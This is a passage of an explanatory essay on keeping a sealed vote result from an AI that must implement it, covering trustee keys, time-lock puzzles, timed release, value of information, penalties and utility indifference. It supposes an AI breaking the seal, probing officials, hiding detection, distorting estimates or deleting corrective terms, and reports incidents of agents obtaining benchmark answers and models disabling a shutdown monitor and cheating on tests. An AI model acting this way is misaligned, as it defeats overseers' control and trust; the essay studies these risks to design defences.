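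In IACR's 2025 election for three directors and four officers, each of the three election trustees held part of the key, and one irretrievably lost theirs. In a statement of 21 November, IACR (2025) said that obtaining the result was technically impossible, declared the election void and announced a new one, to run until 20 December. heise online's *WTF* remarked that the cryptographers had apparently thought collusion a much greater risk than locking themselves out. The trustee resigned, and IACR promised written procedures and a new rule allowing any two of the three trustees to open the result.

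The choice of rule trades one risk against the other. Suppose each trustee has a 5 per cent chance of losing their key during the year and, separately, a 5 per cent chance of giving it to the AI. If the trustees act independently, the risks are as follows.

| Trustees needed to open the result | Chance it never opens | Chance the AI can open it early |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 3 of 3 | 14.3% | 0.01% |
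| 2 of 3 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Under these invented figures, IACR's new rule makes a lost result about twenty times less likely and early opening nearly sixty times more likely, though still rare. Requiring three of five trustees to cooperate makes both failures less likely than requiring two of three. ElectionGuard's *Key Ceremony*, part of the documentation for a toolkit for encrypted elections, uses three of five as its example.

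IACR could recover by asking its members to vote again. A second vote would do more damage in the valley, because the AI would be a year into its work by then and could influence the vote. An AI that expected to prefer the result of a rerun would have a reason to destroy a trustee's key. Keeping paper ballots in a guarded store removes most of this danger, because the assembly can recount them instead of holding a new vote.

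### How independent are the trustees?

The table assumes that one trustee's failure doesn't make another's more likely. Benaloh, Naehrig and Pereira, in *REACTIVE*, examined how real elections handle their keys and found little to support that assumption. Trustees are often ordinary citizens who press the buttons they are told to press, on machines the election authority gave them. Even expert trustees usually run the same software. If that software leaks keys, it leaks all of them, so five trustees offer no more protection than one.

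In Franklin County, Idaho, citizens acted as trustees in 2022 using devices with pre-installed software. The election administrator kept the devices in safes, together with thumb drives holding copies of the keys. Switzerland's postal service spreads its four keys across machines with four different operating systems, but the teams in charge of them all seem to work for the postal service. UCLouvain, a Belgian university, gave its trustees laptops with no hard disks or network connections, and outside experts supervised the trustees as they generated their keys.

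Benaloh and colleagues also point out that the public will blame the organiser if a volunteer loses a key, so the organiser has a good reason to quietly keep copies of all the keys, even with no wish to read anyone's vote. For an AI that maintains the organiser's computers, those copies would be the easiest way to break the seal.

Three trustees sitting around a table can guard against loss more simply. Each gives a copy of their key to the person on their left. Any two of them then hold all three keys between them, and the organiser holds none.

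If enough human trustees meet in private, they can also decrypt the total without leaving a trace, which matters more for a year-long seal than for an election night. Benaloh and colleagues propose replacing the trustees with secure hardware, meaning processors that isolate a program from the rest of the machine and sign a record of what it did. Several such devices would share the key, log every decryption and then certify that they had erased their shares. If the logs showed no decryption before the opening date, the assembly would have evidence that nobody had read the result early.

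However, the devices would decrypt whatever the administrator asked them to, so the logs would expose an early opening but not prevent it. Attackers have also repeatedly extracted secrets from such processors by observing side effects of their operation. As a partial defence, the devices can regularly replace their shares of the key, so that an attacker can't combine shares stolen in March with shares stolen in June to recover it.

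### A lock that needs only time

A time-lock puzzle needs no key-holders. In *Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto* (1996), Rivest, Shamir and Wagner wanted to encrypt a message so that nobody could read it until a set time had passed. The puzzle has to consist of steps that a solver can only take one after another. A short key that would take one computer a year to guess wouldn't work, because a thousand computers could split the possible keys and finish in about nine hours.

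Their method is repeated squaring. The setter multiplies two large secret prime numbers to get *n*, and chooses how many squarings, *t*, the solver must perform. The solver starts with 2, squares it, keeps the remainder after dividing by *n*, squares that, and so on. After *t* rounds the solver has

2^(2^*t*) mod *n*

Each squaring needs the answer to the one before, so extra computers don't help. The setter uses the final number to disguise the key to an encrypted message, and anyone who finishes the squarings can recover that key.

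The setter can't spend a year preparing a one-year puzzle, but the two primes provide a shortcut. Take *n* = 77, which is 7 × 11, and *t* = 10. Starting from 2, the solver squares ten times, getting 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. The setter works out (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60 and divides the exponent, 2^10 or 1,024, by 60. The remainder is 4, and 2^4 is 16, the same answer almost at once. Although 77 is easy to factor, nobody can factor a well-chosen number hundreds of digits long in a reasonable time. A setter who has destroyed the primes therefore has to do the squarings like everyone else.

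The best-known test of the idea began in April 1999, when MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science celebrated its 35th anniversary with a time capsule that was to stay shut for another 35 years. Rivest (2019) recounts in *LCS35 Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle* that the capsule would open when somebody solved a puzzle he had supplied, so he had to design one that would take 35 years to solve. The puzzle, LCS35, required about 80 trillion squarings.

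Bernard Fabrot, a self-taught programmer from Belgium, solved the MIT puzzle in April 2019, 15 years ahead of schedule. MIT CSAIL's *Programmers solve MIT's 20-year-old cryptographic puzzle* reported that he had run an ordinary desktop processor for about three and a half years (Rivest's slides give three years and three months). A team using a new squaring algorithm on a chip configured for the task finished in May, after two months.

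Nobody had found a way to skip any squarings. Rivest told MIT CSAIL that the challenge of doing all 80 trillion still stood, but that the resources needed for each one had fallen much more than he had predicted. Fabrot's processor averaged roughly 750,000 squarings a second and the special chip about 15 million.

That gap is a serious problem for a sealed-result mandate. If the clerk sets a puzzle to take an ordinary processor a year, the special chip would solve it in less than three weeks. If the clerk instead sets it to take the special chip a year, an assembly with only an ordinary processor would wait about twenty years. The AI may be faster than either if it finds a quicker way of squaring or rents faster hardware, and it wouldn't need to break the mathematics behind the puzzle to do so.

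Predicting the fastest chip of the next twelve months is much easier than predicting the fastest of the next 35 years. Rivest was confident enough to issue a replacement puzzle in 2019, which was expected to last until at least 2034, according to MIT CSAIL's *Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle, and Time Capsule of Innovations* (2019). But underestimating computing speed lets the seal be opened early without anyone noticing, and the party with the most to gain from opening it early may be better than the clerk at estimating its own computing speed.

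A puzzle's delay also runs only while a computer is working on it. Rivest and colleagues pointed out that if nobody starts a ten-year puzzle until year five, nobody finishes it until about year fifteen. They thought the method best suited to delays of under a month. For a longer seal, a puzzle may work better as a backup than as the main lock. The trustees could put copies of their keys into a puzzle that should take even the fastest hardware three years. If they lost the originals, the assembly would still get its result, though late.

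### Keys that arrive on a date

If the result must be opened on a particular day, Rivest and colleagues recommended using trusted agents instead. In one version of their scheme, each agent publishes a list of public keys, one for every future date, and releases the matching private key when the date arrives. The clerk splits the key to the sealed result into shares and encrypts each share with a different agent's public key for the opening date. The clerk can choose how many shares are needed to rebuild the key, so that the result can still be opened if a few agents disappear and stays hidden if a few are corrupt.

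The agents have very little to do. They never receive the sealed message or need to know that it exists. In 1996, when storage was a consideration, the researchers calculated that storing one key for each day of the next fifty years would take about 3.6 megabytes.

A network of servers called drand now offers a similar service. Its independent operators jointly sign a new number at regular intervals, and software built on the network can encrypt a message so that only a chosen future signature will unlock it. Each signature requires a set minimum number of servers. If that many conspired, they could produce the signature early and open the seal, and if too many shut down, the signature would never appear and the message would stay locked.

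An AI that wanted to open such a seal early would have to compromise several organisations unconnected to the valley. This is an advantage over using three local trustees, whom the AI might meet at work. The drawback is that trustees could meet and decide what to do if circumstances changed, while the servers keep to their schedule. If a court suspends the mandate in month eleven, the result still becomes readable in month twelve. If a geologist finds a fault under the dam site in month six and the assembly urgently needs to know whether it was about to build a dam, no honest operator can reveal the result early.

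Like the hash commitment, timed release and time-lock puzzles require somebody to know the result to seal it. The assembly can avoid this by combining methods. The trustees of an encrypted vote could lock their private keys with timed release and destroy the originals before anyone decrypts the total. Nobody would then know the result, and no group of trustees could be bribed or tricked into revealing it. But if the trustees made a mistake in locking the keys, nobody would find out until the opening day, because an outsider can't tell a properly encrypted key from junk.

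Ordinary encryption usually reveals roughly how long a message is. That could give away the result, because "forest reserve" is longer than "reservoir". The clerk should make both possible messages the same length before encrypting either.

### Mistakes in the design and the code

A seal can fail even when the underlying mathematics is sound. Benaloh and colleagues found that a published method for creating shared election keys, which came with a security proof, was insecure if most of the trustees were dishonest. If there were three trustees and all three had to cooperate, two of them could choose the public key so that they already knew the matching private key. The third would run every prescribed check without detecting this. The voting system Belenios cited that publication for its security, and avoided the flaw only because its actual procedure included an extra check.

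Programs that implement cryptography have faults too. In an abstract posted by IACR, Kolozyan and colleagues describe a formal model of programs that use zero-knowledge proofs, a technique for proving a statement without revealing anything else. The model covers mismatches between what such a program computes and what it verifies. The researchers used it to find 15 previously unknown vulnerabilities in six widely adopted projects, and developers have since fixed 13. This shows that widely used code can contain flaws that a careful search will expose, though it is not direct evidence of what an AI could find. AI systems can already find exploitable flaws in real software, so a designer should assume that the AI in the valley could search the seal's code as carefully as these researchers searched the six projects.

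The methods compare as follows.

| Seal | Who could open it early | If somebody fails | What the assembly has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper in a safe | The clerk, or anyone who gets into the safe | The assembly recounts the ballots, if it kept them | The clerk and the guards |
| Hash with a long random value | The clerk, or anyone who obtains the random value | Without the random value, nobody can verify the announcement | The clerk's count and discretion |
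| Encrypted vote with trustees | Any group of trustees large enough to decrypt | The result opens if enough trustees still have their keys, and otherwise never | The trustees' independence and their software |
| Time-lock puzzle | The setter, or anyone with faster hardware than the setter expected | The opening is late if nobody runs the computation | The setter's estimate of computing speed |
| Timed release by servers | The clerk, or a large enough group of servers | The result never opens if too many servers shut down | The servers' operators and their software |

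For a single vote in one valley, counting paper ballots by hand may work as well as any newer method. Officials could count the ballots in a room with no computers, put the result in a safe, and publish a hash of the result combined with a long random value. The only code the AI could attack would be the hash function, which cryptographers have studied for decades. The AI could still try to persuade or deceive someone who counted the ballots, and no seal can stop it from forecasting the result from polls. Encrypted voting replaces the people who know the result with a good deal of software. The choice between the two methods depends on whether the assembly thinks the AI is better at getting secrets from people or from computers.

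## Why would the AI want the result early, and how much is it worth?

The more the AI would gain by getting past a seal, the stronger the seal needs to be. In the valley, the AI scores 70 if it prepares for both projects and 100 if it knows the winner from the start, so the result is worth 30 points to it on the first day.

Decision theorists define the value of information as how much better an agent expects to do if it learns a fact before acting than if it doesn't. Even an AI that cares only about carrying out the vote faithfully has a reason to look early, because it could do that job better if it knew the result.

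### Good's theorem

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that, under certain assumptions, an agent never expects to do worse by learning something for free before it chooses. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, sets out the theorem. Exactly one of several possible findings, *E*, is true, and the agent will learn which. It then picks one of its available actions, *f*. If EV(*f*) is the expected value of an action on the agent's present beliefs, and EV(*f* | *E*) is its expected value once the agent has learned *E*, then

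Σ P(*E*) × max EV(*f* | *E*) ≥ max EV(*f*)

Each "max" picks out the best available action. The left side is the expected value of learning the result before choosing, and the right side is the expected value of choosing now.

After learning *E*, the agent can still do whatever it would have done without learning it. If it always did that, the two sides would be equal. It does something else only when the finding makes another action better, so on average it does at least as well. In the valley, the left side is 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 100 = 100, and the right side is 70.

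Information is worth nothing if no possible finding would change what the agent does. Turnout figures, for example, would be worthless to the AI if they were unrelated to who won.

### Looking and interfering

The theorem explains why the AI would want to see the result, but not whether it would also want to change it. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) answers both questions with a causal influence diagram, which has nodes for the agent's decision, its score and the relevant facts. Arrows run from causes to effects, and an arrow from a fact to the decision means that the agent knows that fact when it chooses.

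An agent can have a reason to control a fact only if a chain of arrows runs from its decision, through the fact, to its score. In one of the paper's examples, a system recommends posts and scores points for clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, which affect the clicks, so the system may gain by stirring up strong emotions that make the user more predictable. The designers could instead score it on the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences. The chain would then bypass the user's actual opinions, so the system would have no reason to manipulate them.

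Even if an agent's decision doesn't affect a fact, the agent can gain by observing it if it learns something new about a part of the score that the decision does affect.

In the valley, the vote is already over, so the AI's plan can't affect it. But the result affects the AI's score, and the AI doesn't know what it is. As with direct learning, a sealed-result mandate therefore removes the incentive to interfere with the vote but leaves the incentive to find out the result.

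The AI would still benefit from controlling the vote. If it could dictate the result, it would choose the reservoir, start work at once and score 100, which is 30 points more than it can expect now. Everitt and colleagues distinguish the usefulness of controlling a fact from the ability to control it, and here the AI lacks only the ability. If a rerun or a disputed count gave it that ability, the incentive to interfere would return and be as large as the incentive to look at the result early.

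The AI's actions during the interim can affect what it knows, though not how the vote was decided. It could question the clerk or search the seal's software for a flaw. That choice affects what it learns, which affects its plan and, through the plan, its score. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) note in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* that an agent may intervene on something to get information as well as to control its score directly. An AI with a well-worded mandate could therefore have a reason to tamper with the seal even though it has none to tamper with the vote.

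These diagrams show whether an incentive is possible, but not how strong it is. A missing chain rules an incentive out. If the chain exists, the strength of any incentive depends on the scores and the AI's beliefs.

### Thirty points at most

If *p* is the AI's credence that the reservoir won, its best plan without the result is worth the largest of 70 (prepare for both), 100*p* (start the reservoir) and 100(1 − *p*) (start the forest reserve). With the result it scores 100, so the value of the result is

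100 − max(70, 100*p*, 100(1 − *p*))

| Credence that the reservoir won | Best plan without the result | Expected value | Value of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Prepare for both | 70 | 30 |
| 0.6 | Prepare for both | 70 | 30 |
| 0.8 | Start the reservoir | 80 | 20 |
| 0.9 | Start the reservoir | 90 | 10 |
| 0.95 | Start the reservoir | 95 | 5 |
| 0.99 | Start the reservoir | 99 | 1 |

Learning the result early is worth 30 if the AI's credence that a given project won is between 0.3 and 0.7, because preparing for both projects scores 70 whichever one won. Outside that range, the AI prepares only for the likelier winner, and the result is worth only the AI's expected loss from preparing for the wrong project.

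The AI is most tempted to look at the result early when the vote was close, which is also when the seal is most useful. Not knowing the result keeps the AI even-handed, but it loses 30 points as a result. After a lopsided vote, the AI has little to gain by looking, and the seal protects little.

The 30 points are also the most the AI would give up to learn the result on the first day. With no other restraint, it would neglect other work worth up to 30 points, or risk a penalty that would take away less than 30 on average. The value of learning the result early falls as the opening approaches. If the benefit of knowing builds up evenly over the year, the result is worth 15 points after six months and 2.5 with a month to go.

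### What a forecast captures

The AI can gain most of these points without seeing the result. Suppose it can obtain a forecast that will leave it either 90 per cent confident that the reservoir won or 90 per cent confident that the forest did. Its credence now has to equal the average of what it expects to believe afterwards, so it must expect the forecast to favour the reservoir with probability 0.625:

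0.625 × 0.9 + 0.375 × 0.1 = 0.6

In either case the AI starts the favoured project and expects to score 90. The forecast is worth 20 of the 30 points, and the AI has broken no rules.

Once the AI has the forecast, it would gain only 10 more points from the result itself. Good forecasting therefore gives it less reason to try to break the seal, but also undoes much of the impartiality the seal was meant to protect.

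Weak clues that are worthless to the AI on their own can be valuable together, so an inspector who checks them one at a time can miss their value. For example, a clue might point to the right project 60 per cent of the time. If it points to the reservoir, the AI's credence in the reservoir rises from 0.6 to 0.69, and if it points to the forest, the credence falls to 0.5. The AI prepares for both projects in either case, so the clue alone is worth nothing. But if two independent clues like this both point to the reservoir, the credence rises to 0.77 and the AI starts building. Averaged over everything the two clues might indicate, the pair is worth 2 points.

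An extra source doesn't always add information, however. In the 2019 paper on causal influence diagrams, a system recommends how many calories a person should eat and relies on a step counter because it can't observe physical activity directly. An estimate of walking distance based only on the step count adds nothing. Likewise, a newspaper forecast based only on polls the AI has already read is worth nothing to it.

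### The hedge funds and the referendum

People have paid large sums for early knowledge of a vote. Voting in the United Kingdom's referendum on leaving the European Union ended at 10 pm on 23 June 2016, and meaningful counts arrived only after midnight, so the result was fixed but unknown for about two hours.

Bloomberg Businessweek's 2018 investigation *The Brexit Short* found that at least a dozen hedge funds had bought private exit polls. The pollsters sent some clients new data as often as every hour while voting continued. One pollster, YouGov, charged a fund roughly $1 million, according to people who knew of the deal. A hedge fund manager who had stayed out of the trade said that an hour's lead on the official count would be like a lifetime to an experienced trader, and that the best traders needed only twenty minutes.

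A fund that expected a vote to leave could bet against the pound, which rose above $1.50 that evening and fell to $1.32 by 5:30 the next morning. Another pollster, Survation, had an exit poll that correctly pointed to Leave, according to several sources. YouGov's private poll wrongly put Remain ahead, but its client reportedly did extremely well too. YouGov also produced a public poll for Sky News, which also showed Remain ahead, and Sky's broadcast of it helped push the pound up. Sources told Bloomberg Businessweek that the private poll let the fund anticipate the broadcast. YouGov's founder said the client did not know what the public poll would show.

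It is hard to tell how much the funds earned from the polls. Rokos Capital Management made more than $100 million in a day and Brevan Howard $160 million, and both had reportedly obtained exit-poll data. But Odey Asset Management made about $300 million, and its founder said it had bought no exit poll on the day. Nearly all of the more than 30 people interviewed spoke anonymously. The investigation is therefore better evidence that people will pay to learn a hidden result than of how much they gain from it.

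The funds could profit from early knowledge only while other traders lacked it. But the AI in the valley would gain its 30 points even if everyone else there already knew who had won, because its gain comes from building the right project sooner.

### Where legitimate inference ends

British law restricts exit polls mainly by controlling who may hear about them. *Polling Data and Market Abuse* (2019), a briefing by the law firm Boies Schiller Flexner, explains that before voting ends, nobody may publish a forecast based on what people said after they had voted. Polls of how people intend to vote are legal. "Publish" means making something available to the public or a section of it, so giving an exit poll to one client, or a few, is unlikely to be an offence. After its finance chief spoke to lawyers, YouGov decided that one hedge fund was not a section of the public but several might be.

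In October 2018 the regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), responded to the investigation in a letter to Parliament, according to Bloomberg's *U.K. Regulator to Examine Hedge Funds' Secret Ties to Pollsters*. The FCA's September 2019 guidance, *Polling and Market Abuse Regulation*, says polling data can count as inside information if it is precise, not public and likely to have a significant effect on prices. Trading on such data or passing it on may be an offence. If the data doesn't meet that definition, the market-abuse rules don't stop anyone from collecting it, even while people are voting. The rules' ban on insider dealing also doesn't cover spot currency trades, which are purchases at the current price for prompt delivery, though it can cover currency derivatives.

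The FCA's chief executive, Andrew Bailey, told Parliament in July 2019 that market-abuse rules would not stop selected trading firms from getting polling information before the polls closed. No enforcement case over the 2016 polls appears to have followed.

Copying either rule into a mandate would do little to restrain the AI. A ban on publishing exit polls would not stop the AI from running its own and keeping the results private. A ban on using the data would be as hard to check as an order to disregard a known result.

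It is more useful to distinguish evidence about voters' intentions from evidence about votes already cast. Opinion polls, past elections and the residents' jobs and landholdings indicate how people were likely to vote. The AI needs some of this information for its ordinary work, such as deciding where an access road should run. Exit polls, tally sheets and remarks by people who know the count reflect how people voted, and they can bring the AI much closer to certainty. A mandate could let the AI use the first kind of evidence and forbid it to seek out the second.

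An exit poll shows why the second part matters. If several thousand residents voted and split 52 to 48, a random sample of 1,000 who answered truthfully would identify the winner about nine times in ten. That would be worth the same 20 points as the forecast above, and nobody would have to touch the envelope. Real samples are less random and real voters less truthful, as YouGov's mistake suggests, but an AI that meets residents every day could keep asking them how they voted.

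This rule restricts how the AI can learn about the result, but the AI might still predict it as well as an exit poll could, using a sufficiently detailed model of each voter built only from permitted evidence. If the rule also barred the data behind that model, the AI would know less about the residents it has to consult and would have more to gain from breaking the seal.

Questions to officials are harder to classify, because an ordinary request can also be a way to find out the result. Suppose the AI asks the clerk, who knows the result, for permission to order turbines that take nine months to arrive. If the forest won, the clerk doesn't want the money wasted and objects half the time. If the reservoir won, the clerk never objects. So if the clerk objects, the AI learns that the forest won, and if the clerk doesn't, the AI's credence in the reservoir rises from 0.6 to 0.75. The AI's expected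 score rises from 70 to 80, so the question is worth 10 points even though the AI had a good reason to ask it. Officials who know the result would have to answer as if they didn't, or leave such questions to colleagues who don't know it.

Some clues reach the AI without any effort on its part, so it could respond to the result without ever looking for it. Everitt and colleagues describe a university that uses a model to predict applicants' grades without giving it their race. In their example, race affects which high school a student attends, which affects the quality of their education and so their grade. The model's data includes the high school, so an accurate prediction still varies with race. The designers can prevent this by removing the high school from the data, but then knowing an applicant's race would improve the model's predictions. In the valley, land prices or a member's sudden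 interest in boats could similarly give the AI information about the result.

### When an agent would rather not know

Good's theorem doesn't apply to every agent. Neth questioned a claim that machines unsure of human preferences will always let people switch them off. In doing so, Neth examined the theorem's assumptions and found several kinds of agent that might refuse free information. Most of these agents would still have a reason to open the envelope in the valley.

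One kind of agent gives extra weight to bad outcomes, as in philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory. Such an agent may avoid evidence because it could be misleading. In a simple version, the AI values a plan by starting from the plan's worst possible score and adding each improvement on that score, weighted by the square of its probability. At a credence of 0.6, starting the reservoir is then worth only 36, while preparing for both is still worth 70.

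Now offer this AI a free forecast that is equally likely to leave its credence in the reservoir at 0.85 or 0.35. At 0.85 it would start the reservoir, which it would then value at 0.85² × 100, or about 72. At 0.35 it would prepare for both. Viewed in advance, accepting the forecast brings a 7.5 per cent chance of scoring 0, a 50 per cent chance of 70 and a 42.5 per cent chance of 100. The AI values that prospect at

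0.925² × 70 + 0.425² × 30 ≈ 65

This is less than the 70 it is guaranteed without the forecast, so it declines. An AI that uses the ordinary average would value the same prospect at 77.5 and accept.

The true result carries no such risk, because it guarantees a score of 100, which the cautious AI also values at 100. This kind of caution would discourage the AI from acting on unreliable polls but would give it no reason to leave the envelope shut.

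Imprecise credences, where an agent can place a probability only within a range, can have a similar effect. Suppose the AI is 80 per cent sure that the reservoir won, so it plans to start the reservoir and expects to score 80. It can find out whether the result pleased the assembly's chair, but it can place the probability that she favoured the reservoir only between 0.2 and 0.8.

Whether the AI learns that the result pleased her or disappointed her, its credence in the reservoir spreads to a range from 0.5 to 0.94. An AI that judges each plan by its lowest value in the range will then value starting the reservoir at 50 and prepare for both projects instead. Either way, it will exchange a plan worth 80 for one worth 70, so it would rather not learn her reaction. Again, the AI would still want the result itself, which would leave no range.

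An agent may also doubt its own reasoning. Good's theorem requires the agent to be certain it will update by conditionalization, the standard rule for revising probabilities given new evidence. Neth argues that advanced AI systems will probably lack this certainty, because following the rule exactly is computationally intractable in general and any physical system can malfunction. Even a tiny doubt makes it rational to refuse free information in some situations.

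In the valley, this doubt matters only if it is large. If the AI expects with probability *e* to read the result and then build the wrong project, looking is worth 100(1 − *e*), which is less than the 70 for preparing only if *e* is above 0.3. At a credence of 0.95 the threshold drops to 0.05, but by then the result is worth little to the AI anyway. Besides, the computational problem arises in large networks of connected beliefs, whereas a sealed envelope containing one of two words is very simple evidence.

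The theorem can also fail when the agent's actions are correlated with the facts it is uncertain about, which might happen if voters predicted what the AI would do. Suppose voters who expected the AI to look at the result would have chosen the project on which it scores less. An AI that treats its choices as evidence might then refuse to look. In the valley, the AI scores 100 for building whichever project wins, so it has no such reason to refuse.

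Finally, Good assumes that learning changes neither the agent's options nor its goal. The agent in the cake example avoided its programmer's answer because it would have changed the agent's goal, and a badly drafted mandate could make the AI avoid the result in the same way.

### Evidence from AI systems

All of this describes idealised agents. Neth points out that nothing in the transformer, the design behind most current language models, obviously corresponds to a rule such as maximising expected utility. We therefore have to observe real systems to find out whether they look for hidden information, and two incidents from 2026 are relevant.

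*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation group METR, concluded that the OpenAI agents that attacked the company Hugging Face in July seemed mainly to want to understand how an automated scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test* relayed Anthropic's account that the model had obtained the protected answers to a benchmark, or standard test. Anthropic has slightly lowered the model's published scores on it to discount unintended solutions.

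Neither incident involved a vote or an instruction with hidden contents. The agents sought information about tests they were taking, which can raise a score without any of the intended work. Their situation is closer to that of an AI rewarded for matching the official record than to that of an AI whose mandate refers to the vote itself. An AI with the second mandate, which is the better one, would use the result to do its job properly. The incidents don't show whether it would be more or less willing to break a rule for that purpose, or how often systems behave this way. METR also had to leave much of its analysis to AI agents that it called often unreliable.

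A simple experiment could directly test whether a system responds to the value of information. Researchers could give the system a task under a sealed instruction, leave a way to read the instruction early, and vary how much the system already knows about its contents. If the system does respond to the value of information, it should look more often when its credence is 0.6 and the result is worth 30 points than when its credence is 0.95 and the result is worth 5.

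## Can the incentive to learn the result early be removed?

Learning the result on the first day is worth 30 points to the AI. A designer can leave that gain in place and threaten the AI with a larger loss, or change the AI's goal or powers so that the result is worth nothing to it until the opening. A fixed-mix goal removes the gain, but it also discards the vote.

### Penalties

Suppose an inspector has a 10 per cent chance of discovering that the AI has looked. Looking then scores an average of 100 minus a tenth of the penalty, and not looking scores 70, so the penalty must exceed 300 to deter the AI. A penalty of 200 would reduce the average score for looking by only 20 points, to 80. The AI would still look unless the effort and neglected work involved in breaking the seal took at least 10 points off its score, so the assembly would again be relying on the strength of the seal.

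It is hard to find a penalty that large. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, argues that capable agents will respond to punishment even without being trained to, provided that it hinders their goals and they know about it. But an AI that only wants the winning project built loses nothing by being switched off if a replacement builds the winner. If the assembly cancelled the project, the AI would lose all 100 points, but this would hurt the assembly too, and it would deter the AI only if the chance of detection were above 30 per cent.

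The designers could instead write a deduction of, say, 400 points for being caught looking into the AI's goal. At a 10 per cent chance of detection, looking would then score 60 on average, and the AI would leave the envelope shut. But it would also have a strong reason to avoid detection. If it could give up 5 points to hide that it had looked, and so cut the chance of detection to 1 per cent, looking would score 91.

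Questioning the AI may not help the inspector much. The proofs in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) involve a training method that, for all the developers know, could produce either of two agents. If one would admit to knowing the result and the other would deny it, the inspector couldn't count on having the honest one.

A large deduction also discourages innocent behaviour. If a year of talking to residents carries a 5 per cent chance that an inspector will find the AI knows too much, the expected penalty for those talks is 20 points, and the AI may stop having them.

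Some work on shutdown goes beyond finite penalties. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study of how to interrupt AI agents, cites the view that the value of not evading shutdown should be infinitely larger than the value of the task. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats the shutdown command as an emergency stop whose value doesn't depend on the task. In the valley, an AI with an infinite penalty for looking would never look, however small the chance of detection. But almost any conversation might reveal something about the vote, so the AI would stop talking to people unless the penalty covered only deliberate looking.

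### A term that cancels the gain

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) proposed taking away exactly what an AI would gain from an event, so that it has no reason to seek or avoid the event. He imagined an AI wired to explosives, with a guard ready to detonate them at the first sign of rebellion. A capable AI would seize the detonator before rebelling, unless it valued its own destruction as highly as a successful rebellion.

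Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, described how to do this with an off button. A random device on the wire almost always lets the shutdown signal through, but has a tiny chance of blocking it. Whenever the signal gets through, the designer corrects the AI's score:

corrected score = actual score − expected score if the signal gets through + expected score if the device blocks it

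A similar device could be placed between the sealed file and anyone who tries to read it. If the contents get through, the AI expects to score 100. If the device blocks them, the AI prepares for both projects and expects 70. The compensating term is therefore −100 + 70 = −30. An AI that reads the file and builds the winning project ends up with 70, the same as if it hadn't read the file, so if reading takes even a small effort, the AI does better to leave the file alone.

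Unlike a fixed penalty, the term depends on the AI's credence before it looks, so at a credence of 0.9 it would be only −10. The AI would also still have a reason to build the right project after looking, because building the wrong one would score −30. Giving a flat 70 to any AI that had looked would remove the incentive to look early too, but it would leave the AI no reason to build the right project.

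### Ways around the compensating term

The term applies only when the AI learns the result in a way the designers have defined and can detect. If they detect one early reading in ten, the AI loses 3 points on average and keeps 27. A term attached to the sealed file also doesn't cover hearing the result from a clerk. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) makes a similar point about shutdown. If the compensation equals what the agent would expect once it has reached the off button, the agent may still gain by taking a route that never reaches it.

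Forecasting is harder to cover. Armstrong's 2010 paper recommended using an event whose probability stays constant until it happens, such as a quantum measurement, rather than one whose probability merely reflects ignorance. The AI's credence about a past vote merely reflects its ignorance and can change with every new poll. The designers could say that the AI has "learned" the result once its credence in either project passes 0.95, but it could stop gathering evidence at 0.94. It would then score 94 and keep 24 of the 30 points. If they instead counted every change in its beliefs about the vote as learning, the AI would have less reason to gather evidence that it needs for its ordinary work but that also bears on the vote.

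The AI's own estimates determine the size of the term, so it has a reason to distort them. If it persuaded itself that it would have scored 90 without looking, the term would shrink from −30 to −10, and looking would gain it 20 points. The post *double corrigibility better corrigibility* proposes a second correction that cancels any such gain. That correction works only for gains the AI can foresee using the estimates it has before the change.

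The AI could also hire a contractor who knows the result and let the contractor choose which ground to clear. It could then score close to 100 without learning the result itself.

An indifferent AI also has no reason to keep the arrangement working. Armstrong's 2015 paper warned that an AI indifferent to its off button might dismantle the button for raw materials. In the valley, the AI might delete the software guarding the sealed file to free up storage, or even delete the compensating term. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) pointed out that deleting a corrective term of this kind doesn't change an agent's expected reward. It suggested changing the formula very slightly so that deletion would reduce the expected reward a little.

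Arbital's *Utility indifference* sets the more demanding goal of an AI that wants to keep the switch working but doesn't want to cause or prevent its use. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) works toward this by giving a separate reward for a working switch and ranking it above the ordinary task. A similar reward for an intact seal would give the AI a reason to guard it. But if that reward always came first, the AI might resist a court that ordered the seal opened early after a geologist found a fault under the dam.

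Armstrong also used the term to let an agent change goals without resisting or encouraging the change. An AI could follow the 60:40 mixture until the opening and then switch to the winning option. It would have no reason to learn the result early, but it would plan as though the opening would never come. Like an AI with a fixed-mix goal, it would therefore start the reservoir on the first day. Armstrong acknowledged that such an agent will sacrifice anything it may value later for a tiny gain now.

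### Recent work on indifference

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) proposes a newer method for AIs that might resist changes to their goals. The agent can reject any change without penalty. For each action, it immediately receives the total score it predicts it would earn under its original goal if it rejected the change, plus a fixed bonus if it accepts. It cares only about this immediate reward. Spending effort on blocking a change would only lower the prediction, so the agent doesn't do it, and the bonus makes it accept. Hudson proves that, in the formal model, until somebody requests a change, the agent does as well on its original goal as it would without the method.

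The agent earns the bonus for being willing to accept a change, whether or not one arrives, so the bonus gives it no reason to provoke one. In one experiment, Hudson compared this bonus with a reward for the changes themselves. Agents on a grid earned rewards for picking fruit, and picking unripe fruit under supervision triggered a change to their goal. A standard agent that also received a large reward for each change often ignored ripe fruit beside it and went looking for supervised fruit. The agent with the new method stayed closest to the intended behaviour.

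Hudson also tested three language models on coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating. The models knew that a monitor would shut them down if it detected an intention to cheat. When instructed to pass the tests and told that they could disable the monitor, they did so 73 per cent of the time. When given the modified goal in the prompt, they disabled it 1 per cent of the time. They still cheated in about 92 per cent of cases, so the change removed their motive for avoiding shutdown without otherwise improving their conduct.

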